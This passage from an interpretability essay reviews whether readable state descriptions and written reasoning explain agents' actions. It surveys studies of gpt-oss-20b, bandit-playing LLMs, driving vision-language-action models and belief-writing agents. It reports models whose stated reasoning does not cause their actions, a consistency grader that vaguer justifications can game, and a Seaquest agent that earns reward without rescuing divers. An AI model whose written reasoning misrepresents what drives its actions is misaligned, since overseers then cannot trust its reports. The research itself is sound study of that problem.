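Their results also suggest that the Doom example may slightly understate how well training can correct the mistake. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent made the mistake much less often. The 5% of Doom states with both objects on one side could similarly push the agent towards following the demon. But a small number of exceptions isn't always enough. In a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide even when the cheese's position varied within a small area around it. Training may therefore remove a shortcut in one agent but not in another, and the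 agent's descriptions would read the same either way.

### Information that the agent has but doesn't follow

An agent may also have the right information and choose an action that doesn't fit it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for this in a setting close to the key-and-door game. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a 9-by-9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model received the whole grid as typed characters with coordinates, along with a note of whether it held the key, but no record of earlier steps. It then wrote a reasoning trace and chose to move left, right, up or down. The text was the model's only source of information about its surroundings, though it was a map rather than sentences. The main analysis covers 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

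Okcu and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal vectors to estimate what information it had. The probes predicted the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Combining the three predictions gives a probability for each possible state. The researchers call these probabilities the model's "belief", which here is shorthand for information that a probe can recover.

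They then estimated how much the model valued each state by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to preferences. If the model usually moves to one square when it could have moved to another, the method gives the first a higher value. With g for the value and sₐ for the state that action a leads to, the estimated probability of each action is proportional to

exp(g(sₐ)),

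and the method adjusts g until these probabilities fit the model's recorded choices as well as possible.

Beliefs and values together give a measure of how badly an action fits the agent's own information. Let V(a) be the average value of the state that action a leads to, weighted by the belief. Let V* be the average value the agent could reach if it learned its true state before choosing. Then

R = max V(a′) − V(a),

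I = V* − max V(a′),

where a is the action taken and the maximum runs over all four actions a′. R is the belief-action gap, the value lost by not taking the action that looks best given the belief. I is the value lost because the belief is uncertain, which no single choice could avoid. Their sum, V* − V(a), is the total expected regret.

For example, suppose the belief puts the agent on one square with probability 80% and on another with probability 20%. From the first square, moving up leads to a state worth 5 and moving right to a state worth 1. From the second, moving up leads to a state worth 0 and moving right to a state worth 4. On average, moving up is worth 4 and moving right 1.6. If the agent knew its square, it could always pick the better move, for an average of 4.8. An agent that moves right therefore has R = 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and I = 4.8 − 4 = 0.8, so most of its loss comes from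 choosing the worse move given its belief.

Okcu and colleagues compared the actions the model chose after reasoning with actions they forced it to choose straight away:

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, but a gap remained. Its position also became harder to recover. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the improvement in R did not simply come from a sharper estimate of the state. The probe results seem to support this, though the network may still encode the position in a form that the probes can't detect.

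The fitted values are a weaker part of the measurement. They predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for a random choice among four actions. An action counts as a loss in R whenever another action ranks higher under the fitted values, so badly fitted values can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Some of the fall in R may therefore come from the better fit after reasoning.

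A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that the agent had information it didn't act on. In a grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues trained the same kind of value model on the same internal vectors, once to predict the agent's actual moves and once to predict the best moves. It predicted the actual moves correctly 45.4% of the time and the best moves 96.0% of the time. The best move is easier to predict partly because it is fixed, while the agent's choices involve some randomness. But the vectors evidently contained enough information to find a good move, and the agent often made a different one.

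### Walking into a reported wall

In the three clearest cases, gpt-oss-20b moved towards a blocked square. When Okcu and colleagues gave it the same map again and asked whether that square was a wall, it correctly answered each time that it was.

Anyone reading the map could have said the same. In the earlier example of a describer that never mentions locks, the description helps explain why the agent keeps trying a locked door. Here the description makes the action harder to understand, because it contains a good reason not to take it. The reader can usefully rule out missing information as the cause, but still doesn't know why the model took the action.

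Three cases chosen from the model's failures can't show how often this happens, and Okcu and colleagues present them only as illustrations. They also warn that a direct question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it chose its action. For example, a model can notice the wall when asked about it, even if it overlooked the wall a moment earlier.

In 95 runs, the researchers cut each reasoning trace off at many points and made the model choose an action immediately. The action it chose changed six times on average before settling, usually around the middle of the trace. The map in the prompt stayed the same throughout, so reading it could not reveal which action the model would choose at a given point.

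For a smaller set of decisions, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model six factual questions about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. Among 682 changes of preferred action, only 14 came with any answer changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so most of the changes did not come from getting these facts right or wrong. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those it answered all six questions correctly both before and after the switch. The questions covered only local facts, so the model could have lost track of something else, such as the route to the goal.

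### Changing the text and changing the vectors

To find out what does control the action, Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to, and 13 to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the map.

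A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and inserted a claim that its second-ranked move was correct. When the model gave less than 70% probability to the move it would eventually have made, it switched to the suggested move every time. At 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the top-ranked move in only 9.6% of cases. A log of only the maps would therefore omit text that strongly influences what the agent does.

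Edits to the model's internal vectors had much less effect. The researchers chose vectors near the end of the available reasoning, from which another program could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Pushing these vectors in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the vectors for up to 12 tokens with those from another trace produced the other trace's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues note that different edits might work better, so the vectors may still play a part in the choice. But finding readable information inside a network doesn't show that it controls the action, so the objection applies to that information as well as to readable inputs.

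This evidence comes from one model in small, predictable grid worlds, and the main analysis uses a single layout. The model also had not learned from rewards in that grid. Thousands of training games there might have taught it not to walk into walls and tied its choices much more closely to the map. The study shows that a gap between information and action can occur in an agent with readable input, but does not show how large that gap is in agents trained for their task.

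### Right calculations and wrong choices

Language models can also work out the right action, write it down and then take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. The agent has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often, and picks the button with the highest total.

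Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a Google language model, to write out the UCB method, calculate the totals and act on them. The prompt listed every earlier button press and its reward, so the model's input was complete and easy to read. Over 64 games of 50 steps, the model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When the calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but on either figure the model usually went against its own calculation.

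A person who read the record of presses, and even the calculation, would have expected a different button. Knowing that the model tends to choose familiar buttons still helps predict its choices, but that fact is about the policy and came from comparing many inputs with many actions.

Training on rewards may reduce the problem. Schmied and colleagues trained two smaller Gemma2 models on their own reasoning and the rewards that followed, and report that this narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. After training, the smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons. The 2019 argument is about agents that learn from rewards. These results suggest that figures from language models without this training overstate the gap in such agents, though the 87% and 21% come from the largest model, which Schmied and colleagues didn't train.

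*PaperGuide* (2026) describes a similar test with three buttons and 7-billion-parameter models. When their reasoning was correct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct button 41.6% of the time and PaperGuide-7B, a model for reading research papers, 50.3%. But their reasoning was correct in only 13.7% and 16.5% of steps, respectively, so their failures more often came from not identifying the best button than from identifying it and choosing another.

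The gap also appears in longer tasks. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asks models factual questions about the same states in which they have to act. Its tests include ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. On a full benchmark, failure to act on known facts was the main source of error for every strong system. One model, JEV, read the ALFWorld states almost perfectly but still chose poor actions. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its result by 16 points, and no amount of additional facts had the same effect.

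A sub-goal such as finding a clean plate is already part of a decision, because it selects what to do about the facts. A more detailed state description would not have supplied it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* also traces the errors to several causes: a model may fail to combine facts that it gets right individually, be thrown off by an irrelevant detail, or pick the wrong next step. All three errors can follow the same clear and accurate description, so a reader who has only that text can't tell which one occurred. The TextCraft models are a milder example of this problem, since they all read their observations well but played very differently.

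### Readable inputs as a precondition

Defenders of state descriptions can reply that nobody can explain a decision in terms of inputs that nobody understands. Glanois and colleagues likewise treat readable inputs as part of what makes decisions explainable. For example, a skiing agent built by Delfosse and colleagues uses a decision tree that steers right when the horizontal distance to the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels. A person can follow that rule because the input has a name and a meaning. If the tree tested "input 14" instead, it would have the same structure but explain very little.

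Saulières describes several methods that depend on readable inputs. Some convert a game image into a list of characters and their positions before fitting a decision tree to the agent's behaviour. PolicyExplainer, a visual tool that answers questions such as "Why?" and "Why not?" about an agent's action, works only if the state's features are interpretable.

But people can sometimes explain what a policy does even when its input isn't readable. The CoinRun agent took in pixels, and "it runs to the right-hand end" is still a good explanation of its behaviour. To explain a policy, people need to be able to name the features it responds to. This is easier with a description-based policy because the describer has already named the features, provided the agent doesn't treat those names as mere labels. With pixels, the important feature may be a pattern that no one has a word for.

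The reply is therefore mostly right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a readable input is a precondition for an explanation and can exist without one. The medikit-avoiding policy has a perfectly readable input, and people who read its log still get the wrong idea about why it turns.

Readable inputs are more directly useful for ruling out some reasons for a decision. If the describer never mentions medikits and nothing else in the text reveals their presence, the agent can't be avoiding them. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the Pong shortcut by removing an input, and the corrected agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. But they learned which input to remove by reading the decision tree, and ruling out one reason leaves all the others that fit the remaining text.

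### Small input spaces

The objection is much weaker when there are few possible descriptions. The demon-and-medikit level has four, so anyone can give each one to the policy and write down the action. The two columns of actions are then visibly different, and one depends only on the medikit. As with the 27-row table for the simplified Doom, the reader can answer any question like "What would it have done if the demon had been on the right?" Glanois and colleagues consider being able to answer such questions part of thoroughly understanding a model's decisions.

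This is a good reply, with two qualifications. First, someone has to run the policy on descriptions that may hardly ever occur in its log, as well as read them. The readable text makes the results easy to interpret, but an observer who only watches the agent play keeps seeing the first two rows.

Second, a full table doesn't always explain a decision satisfactorily. The grid used by Okcu and colleagues has just 142 possible states, so a researcher could run gpt-oss-20b many times on each and estimate the probability of every move. The resulting table would show where the model tends to walk into walls and how often. A person could follow it as a rule from input to action, and in that sense the decision would be interpretable. But the table might contain no pattern simpler than the list itself, and someone who asked why the model walked into the wall at one square would learn only that it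 often does.

The four-row table explains more because its rows fit a short rule, "turn away from the medikit". When there are few inputs, people can always find such a rule if it exists, but it may not exist. There are far too many full Doom descriptions for anyone to make a table of them.

### What the 2019 paper claimed

A third reply is that the objection attacks a claim Schwartz and colleagues did not make. They claimed only to contribute to interpretability and left explanations of actions to future work. They said such explanations might be words, examples or anything else their audience could interpret. They also wanted agents that use "language in states, actions, and time", so readable states were only part of their aim.

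This defence is fair for most of their paper. Readable inputs can contribute to interpretability without being sufficient for it, and the decision trees in Pong and the skiing game show how such inputs contribute once the policy is readable too. The defence is weaker for their remark that coping with ambiguity makes a model more transparent, and it doesn't help Rahman and Xue, who made their claim about the policy itself. Their FrozenLake agent could have been following the holes, the edges of the board or a memorised route, and its descriptions would have been equally easy to read in each case.

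## Scene descriptions that the agent writes itself

Many newer robots and driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and then outputs a movement. They have no separate describer. Given an observation o, the model first samples the text z from π(z | o) and then the action a from π(a | z, o).

The image o is an input to both steps, so the guarantee that holds when a description is the agent's only input doesn't apply here. A driving agent could write that the road is clear and still brake for a pedestrian in the image, or write that a pedestrian is crossing and drive on.

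The order of the output also matters. These models generate it piece by piece, so a sentence that comes after a movement may describe it correctly but can't have caused it. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to move a robot arm and state its next step in English. The movements were slightly closer in direction to an expert's when the model produced the movement before the sentence, though they were poor in both orders.

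### A chain from scene to path

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines what it would take for the text to produce the action. The paper's driving model writes three pieces of text before it plans a path. The first, z₁, describes the scene, for example that a fallen tree blocks the lane and the next lane is clear. The second, z₂, justifies a response, such as going round the tree. The third, z₃, names the manoeuvre by picking one speed decision and one steering decision from fixed lists. The path, a, is a series of 24 points covering the next six seconds.

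In a faithful policy, each step depends only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃).

The image enters only at the start. Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if the text is a causal mediator of the action, meaning that the image affects the path only through the text. Researchers can test this by overwriting a step. If they replace "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should plan a right turn, whatever the image shows. In symbols,

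p(a | do(z₃ = turn right), o) = p(a | z₃ = turn right),

where "do" marks a value that someone has imposed. The image o has no influence on the right-hand side. Overwriting an earlier step, such as the scene description, should change the later steps and, through them, the path.

Taken literally, this definition rules out good driving. The model's vocabulary has seven speed decisions and eleven steering decisions, so z₃ has 77 possible values and can convey at most about 6.3 bits about the scene, which is too little to follow a particular bend in the road. Under a more realistic standard, the text would determine the manoeuvre and the image would determine details like the curve of the lane. Foutter and colleagues' model has access to the image throughout, so its design enforces neither standard.

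### Consistent text and causal text

Foutter and colleagues think overwriting is generally impractical as a training objective, so they check whether the steps are consistent with each other. They compare five pairs: image and scene description, scene description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. Comparing the last pair catches cases where the car picks a suitable label for its manoeuvre but doesn't do what its justification describes. An output passes only if all five pairs match.

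They prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always passes, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient, because one part of a network could plan the path from the image while another part describes the same image. If both parts work well, all five pairs will match, but overwriting the text won't change the car's path.

The proof also assumes that each step makes sense given the one before, which doesn't follow from causation alone. Suppose a car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that someone is crossing, and brakes because of that sentence. Its output still fails the first check. A car that always turned left after writing "turn right" would fail too, even though anyone could steer it by editing its text. So a check may fail because the car misperceived the scene or used words oddly, even when the text controls the action.

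### Better paths without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues first asked whether better driving comes with better text. They used a family of models called Alpamayo. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes one member, Alpamayo 1.5, as an open 10-billion-parameter model that writes its reasoning and then plans the next 6.4 seconds. On 200 driving samples, they compared a version from before reinforcement learning with one from after it. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured how far each planned path was from the one an expert driver took.

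Reinforcement learning improved the path's sideways position most reliably when it also improved the agent's text. But the position often improved even when the texts from before and after training both misdescribed the scene, or when the earlier text was better. Progress along the road improved about equally whether or not the two texts fit the scene, as long as they were similar to each other.

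Foutter and colleagues call this link between text and path inconclusive. That seems right, because the 200 samples are split into six categories, some of them small. The result also doesn't show that Alpamayo's path is independent of its text, since reinforcement learning could have trained the model to produce a better path from the same sentence.

### A critic as a source of reward

The researchers then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that each of the five pairs is consistent. They used 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half were ordinary annotations or outputs from the driving model, and half contained deliberate errors, such as a scene description taken from another drive. In a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95% of examples, depending on the pair.

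During reinforcement learning, the driving model lost reward for distance from the expert's path and gained the sum of log c over the five pairs, where c is Pinocchio's probability. A pair with c = 0.9 costs the model about 0.1, while a pair with c = 0.01 costs 4.6, so one clear contradiction outweighs several small doubts. A further term rewarded correct formatting. Foutter and colleagues tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

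| Source of reward | Outputs with all pairs consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None (learning from examples only) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| A model's comparison with expert reasoning and path | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Foutter and colleagues report these results as faithfulness gains of 4% over training on expert reasoning and 18% over training on path accuracy. Both figures are percentage points and measure consistency. In American scenes, the gains were 2.4 and 17.4 points. Pinocchio helped most in matching the path to the text. But the model trained on expert reasoning described the scene more accurately, with 76.9% of its descriptions fitting the image, compared with 69.2% for Pinocchio.

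Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the final outputs, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's particular judgements. Gemini was also instructed to count a justification as consistent with the path if it was too vague to make a definite claim about movement, so a driving model could get a better grade by writing vaguer justifications.

The check on the second pair has a more basic problem. It is supposed to test whether the justification follows from the scene description, but Gemini is instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and disregard the description. A justification that relies on a cyclist in the image would pass even if the scene description never mentioned the cyclist, although the chain is meant to prevent justifications from bypassing the description.

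Another training method came closer to testing causation. It rewarded the model when its planned path was more probable after its own text than after text for a different manoeuvre. Only 43.9% of the resulting outputs were fully consistent, about the same as when the model was rewarded for path accuracy alone. The reward was designed to make the path depend more on the text, but the researchers did not measure whether it did.

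### Hazards added to the image

To test unusual situations, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini edit a hazard into each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire, a vehicle on the wrong side of the road or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the edit. The model trained with Pinocchio got full marks in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Full marks required the text and path to fit both each other and the hazard. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and about three.

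The models differ more in their separate path scores. Alpamayo 1.5 changed its path appropriately in 15.4% of scenes and the Pinocchio-trained model in 31.8%, but the latter's text identified the hazard and gave a suitable response in only 18.2%. In at least nine scenes, the path received full marks but the text did not. The image probably influenced some of those paths directly, although the text may have mentioned a few of the hazards vaguely.

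### Overwriting the reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the overwriting test on four driving models. They let each model write its reasoning, changed the text and had the model plan a path from the same images. Because any new wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to see how far the path moved without images.

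Replacing Alpamayo 1.5's written decision with a different one moved its planned path by 0.64 metres on average and its end point by about 2.1 metres. The average shift was 19.5% of the shift from blanking the cameras. That percentage may make the text seem less important than it is, because a car without images could plan almost anything, while a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" calls for a shift of only a metre or two.

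But Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't need the text. Deleting it changed the planned path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) also hid the reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path. On rare situations such as accidents and road closures, the average score went from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 10. The newer Alpamayo 2 went from 5.06 to 5.10. So a misleading sentence can pull the car off its path, even though the model plans about as well without one.

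In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that contradictory reasoning did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path. They tested this on only one scene, so the results of Manalu and colleagues, who used 349 driving events, are better evidence.

Another model, AutoVLA, shows that text can match an action without doing much to cause it. In 187 of the 202 scenes where its text stated a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side. Yet replacing the decision in the text with one from another scene moved the path by only 0.01 metres more than a paraphrase did. Rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.20 metres, and deleting the text moved it by 0.45 metres. AutoVLA seems to depend more on the presence of text than on its content.

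Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to the content of its text, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. The true agreement is probably higher, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the end point. On a bend, a car that moves slightly right within its lane can still end up far to the left of where it started.

They also erased objects that the models had given as reasons for their actions. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing objects, so the text did depend on the image. But the new path sometimes did not match the new text.

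Text has much more control over the behavior of some robots. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave GraspVLA, a robot policy, reasoning for a different task from the one it was instructed to do. It completed the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never completed the instructed task. This may be because a picture of a table doesn't show which object to pick up, so the policy has to get that from text, whereas a picture of a road already contains most of what a driving model writes about it.

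Designers can also ensure that the text affects the agent's driving by computing the path from it. Wagner and colleagues extracted the steering and speed decisions from each model's reasoning and used a simple motion program to carry them out. This improved the average driving score of eight of the ten models they tested. The scores of the two best drivers, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, fell by 0.39 and 0.37. For those two, the original path was usually better than the action described in the text.

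### Agents that act only on a written belief

Another way to make the text matter is to take away everything else. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, built language-model agents that keep a written summary, called a belief, of what they have learned so far. At each turn, the model first updates the belief:

bₜ ~ π(· | bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

It then chooses an action from the new belief alone:

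aₜ ~ π(· | bₜ).

The model also receives the rules and the turn number, but the belief is its only information about what has happened in the game. The guarantee therefore holds again, and a reader needs only the latest belief to see what information the model has about earlier turns, however long the game has lasted.

In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, DeepSeek R1 had to find the word "guard". Its belief listed C, O, N and Y as excluded and R as present. After guessing "stare", it added that A was third and R fourth, and that S, T and E were excluded. Anyone can check these statements against the game's feedback and then judge whether the next guess fits them.

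Lidayan and colleagues tested three models on five tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and diagnosing a customer's problem. When the models acted on their written beliefs instead of the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though in some tasks there was little or no loss. The worst losses usually occurred because a written belief left out a fact or got one wrong, and the mistake persisted in later steps.

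Those mistakes were visible in the text. Some beliefs contained faulty deductions, such as the claim that a secret code could not repeat a digit, and others recorded events that had never happened. In a game of Twenty Questions where the answer was "waistcoat", DeepSeek R1's belief after 15 questions described a strapless bridal garment that is not worn over other clothes, so a reader who knew the answer could see that the agent had ruled it out.

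The text doesn't always show where an error came from. In the same game, Gemini wrongly wrote in its belief that the garment had short sleeves. Gemini tended to copy the answers to its questions word for word, and another language model supplied those answers, so the error may have come from one of them. Checking this would require the record of questions and answers, which the agent itself no longer had.

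Removing the history was essential because DeepSeek R1, when given both the history and its own belief, often did not use the belief and worked everything out again from the history. A person could read the belief just as easily, but it might have played no part in the agent's choice.

Training can recover much of the lost performance. Lidayan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to find a three-character code. Agents with the full history made 9.7 wrong guesses on average, and agents that acted on beliefs made 10.8. An extra reward for beliefs that listed exactly the characters still possible in each position reduced the average for belief-based agents to 9.0. In a programming task, where there was no exact belief to check against, the researchers rewarded beliefs from which the model could reconstruct the latest message. Programs written with this reward passed 47.9% of tests,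 compared with 45.5% without it and 51.9% with the full history.

The reward in the code game also helps readers because it ties the belief to facts that a program can check. Since the model both writes and reads the text, training on success alone would allow it to give words meanings that human readers don't share. Lidayan and colleagues found that the trained beliefs remained readable, but they judged this by inspecting examples and did not test whether other people could understand them.

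*PABU* (2026) also trains agents to act on a compact written belief. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) points out that an ordinary summary tends to turn several possibilities into one definite statement. Once the history is gone, neither the reader nor the agent can tell whether "The key is in the kitchen" was observed or guessed. Its agents therefore write separate claims about their surroundings and label each with how certain it is.

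## From a readable input to an explanation of the action

A state description lists facts that an agent could have used. To explain an action, a person also needs to know which of those facts mattered and how they led to it. Researchers have several ways of finding this out, and most work better when the input is readable.

### Scoring the words

An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Samek and colleagues, whose 2017 paper Schwartz and colleagues cited for their claim about ambiguity, compared two ways of calculating it. Let f(x) be the network's score for one output, such as "shoot" in Doom, and let xᵢ be the vector for word i. Sensitivity analysis gives that word the score

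Rᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖,

which measures how fast f changes when the word's vector changes slightly.

A word can have a high score of this kind without having contributed much. In an example from Samek and colleagues, a network recognises a rooster, partly hidden behind yellow flowers, by its red comb and wattle. Sensitivity analysis highlights the flowers instead, because changing those pixels could reveal more of the bird.

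Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score f(x) itself. It starts at the output and works backwards through the network. At each layer, a unit k with relevance Rₖ shares it among the units that feed into it, so that unit j receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ [xⱼwⱼₖ / (Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ + ε)] · Rₖ.

Here xⱼ is the activity of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose unit k has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two other units. Their shares are 3/2 × 2 = 3 and −1/2 × 2 = −1, which again add up to 2. With ε = 0, the total relevance stays the same in every layer, so the word scores add up to f(x). A word with a negative score counts against the output.

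Samek and colleagues tried both methods on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. They trained a convolutional network, much like the one in the Doom agents, on word vectors to identify the topic of each post. For a post that the network correctly labelled as medical, both methods gave high scores to "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". Relevance propagation also gave negative scores to "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which suggest a post about space. Sensitivity analysis can't show that a word counts against a label because its scores are never negative.

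To check the scores, Samek and colleagues deleted words by setting their input values to zero, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how accuracy changed over 4,154 posts. If the scores identify the words the network relies on, accuracy should fall quickly. It fell further when the words were ranked by relevance propagation than by sensitivity analysis. This is a better test than asking people whether the highlighted words look sensible, but it compares averages and doesn't show that the scores for any particular post are right. Also, a post without its main words is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the errors may occur because the input is unfamiliar.

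### Credit for a fact that the policy ignores

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, avoid blanking out words. A fact's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that fact joins a set of other facts. For n facts it is

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where C runs over all sets of the other facts and v(C) is the policy's output given only the facts in C. A policy normally needs the whole description, so someone has to decide what v(C) means. *ReShap* averages the policy's output over the complete states that the agent is likely to meet, given the facts in C. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can give credit to a fact that has no effect on the policy.

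The two Doom policies from the earlier example, one that turns towards the demon and one that turns away from the medikit, show how. Suppose the demon is on the left, the medikit is on the right, and the medikit-avoiding policy turns left. Given no facts, the average probability of a left turn is 0.5. Given the medikit's position, it is 1. Given only the demon's position, it is 0.95, because the medikit is on the opposite side in 95% of training states. The Shapley values are therefore

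demon: ½ · [(0.95 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.225,

medikit: ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.95)] = 0.275.

The demon gets 45% of the credit under the medikit-avoiding policy, which never uses the demon's position. For the demon-following policy the two values are swapped, so a person who saw either pair would probably conclude that both objects mattered. Filling in the missing position at random, regardless of where the other object is, correctly gives 0 for the demon and 0.5 for the medikit under the medikit-avoiding policy. But this method gives much more weight to states that are rare in training, and in a larger game many of the states it used might be impossible.

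Pong has the same kind of correlation. Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps for agents trained on images. The maps correctly included the opponent's paddle, but they gave people no reason to suspect that the agents would fail without it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general objection that such methods identify the inputs that affect a decision but not how the policy uses them. "Medikit" could get a high score whether the agent runs towards the medikit or away from it. The scores can also depend on presentation. Aissi and colleagues found that changing the layout of a prompt changed which parts of it were important for their models.

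### Changing one fact

A counterfactual edit directly tests whether a fact affects the policy's choice of action. The tester records the policy's action probabilities for a description, changes one stated fact, and runs the policy again with the same memory and list of commands. The effect is the distance D between the two sets of probabilities, as defined earlier for paraphrases. The tester should compare this distance with D for a harmless paraphrase, much as Manalu and colleagues did with driving models.

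Starting with the demon on the left and the medikit on the right, the edits give these results:

| Edit | Policy that follows the demon | Policy that avoids the medikit |
|---|---|---|
| none | turns left | turns left |
| move the demon to the right | turns right | turns left |
| move the medikit to the left | turns left | turns right |
| swap the two objects | turns right | turns right |

Either edit alone distinguishes the policies. Swapping the objects does not, because it preserves the correlation between them. A useful edit usually must create a description that is rare in the log.

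Testing whether an edit to the description changes the action is easy when the description is the policy's only input. If the policy also receives the screen image, the edited text contradicts the image, and an unchanged action may only mean that the policy relied on the image. The edited text must also be consistent. For example, if the tester removes one of "two demons", the number has to change too.

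Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that matter when either one is enough to produce the action. For example, a policy might turn left if the demon is on the left or the medikit is on the right. If both are true in the starting state, moving either object alone leaves the action unchanged, so neither fact seems to matter until both objects are moved. A screen divided into 31 patches has 465 pairs to test, and testing larger groups soon becomes impractical.

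Delfosse and colleagues did something similar in Pong by changing the game itself. Hiding the opponent removed information the agents had throughout training, so they may have failed partly because the input was unfamiliar. In another version, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. This is a cleaner test because every object stays visible and the main change is that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball. Many policies trained on the normal game fail in this version too.

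Some researchers use "counterfactual" for a change to the action instead of the input. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about an agent controlling the water levels in four connected tanks. If a user asks what would happen with pump 1 set to 2.5 volts, the system simulates it. The simulation can show that the agent's own choice led to better results, but not which facts the agent responded to.

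### Rules that people can follow

A more ambitious approach is to make the policy itself readable, as Delfosse and colleagues did by replacing their network with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree showed that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, but no one yet knew why. The researchers then examined the opponent's movements and discovered the link with the ball. They suggest that the agent preferred the paddle as a guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

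A readable rule lets a person correct the policy as well as understand it. Kohler and colleagues converted trees into short Python programs. One of the six tests in their Pong program used the opponent's vertical position, which they replaced with the ball's position. The edited program played the normal game as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent stopped moving. The edit required no retraining, whereas Delfosse and colleagues had trained a new agent without the opponent's position.

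In Seaquest, a submarine game, players are supposed to rescue divers, but the agent earned its rewards by killing enemies. Kohler and colleagues added one line of code that made the submarine go up after collecting a diver, and the share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. They could write that line only because the program had a named variable for the diver.

The named inputs have to suit the kind of rule that uses them. When Delfosse and colleagues removed calculated relations such as distance and speed from the inputs, their decision trees got worse in six of nine games, but their neural networks got noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute the relations internally. A state description that lists only positions may therefore be enough for a network but a poor basis for a readable tree.

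*ReShap* illustrates how an agent's rules are easier to understand when their inputs have meaningful names. One of its trees for Ms. Pac-Man leads to action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These features come from an image network, so people can follow the rule but still can't tell what the agent is responding to. For a moon-landing game, the same method produced a tree that tests the lander's vertical speed and rate of rotation before firing the main engine. People can understand that rule because its inputs are physical quantities.

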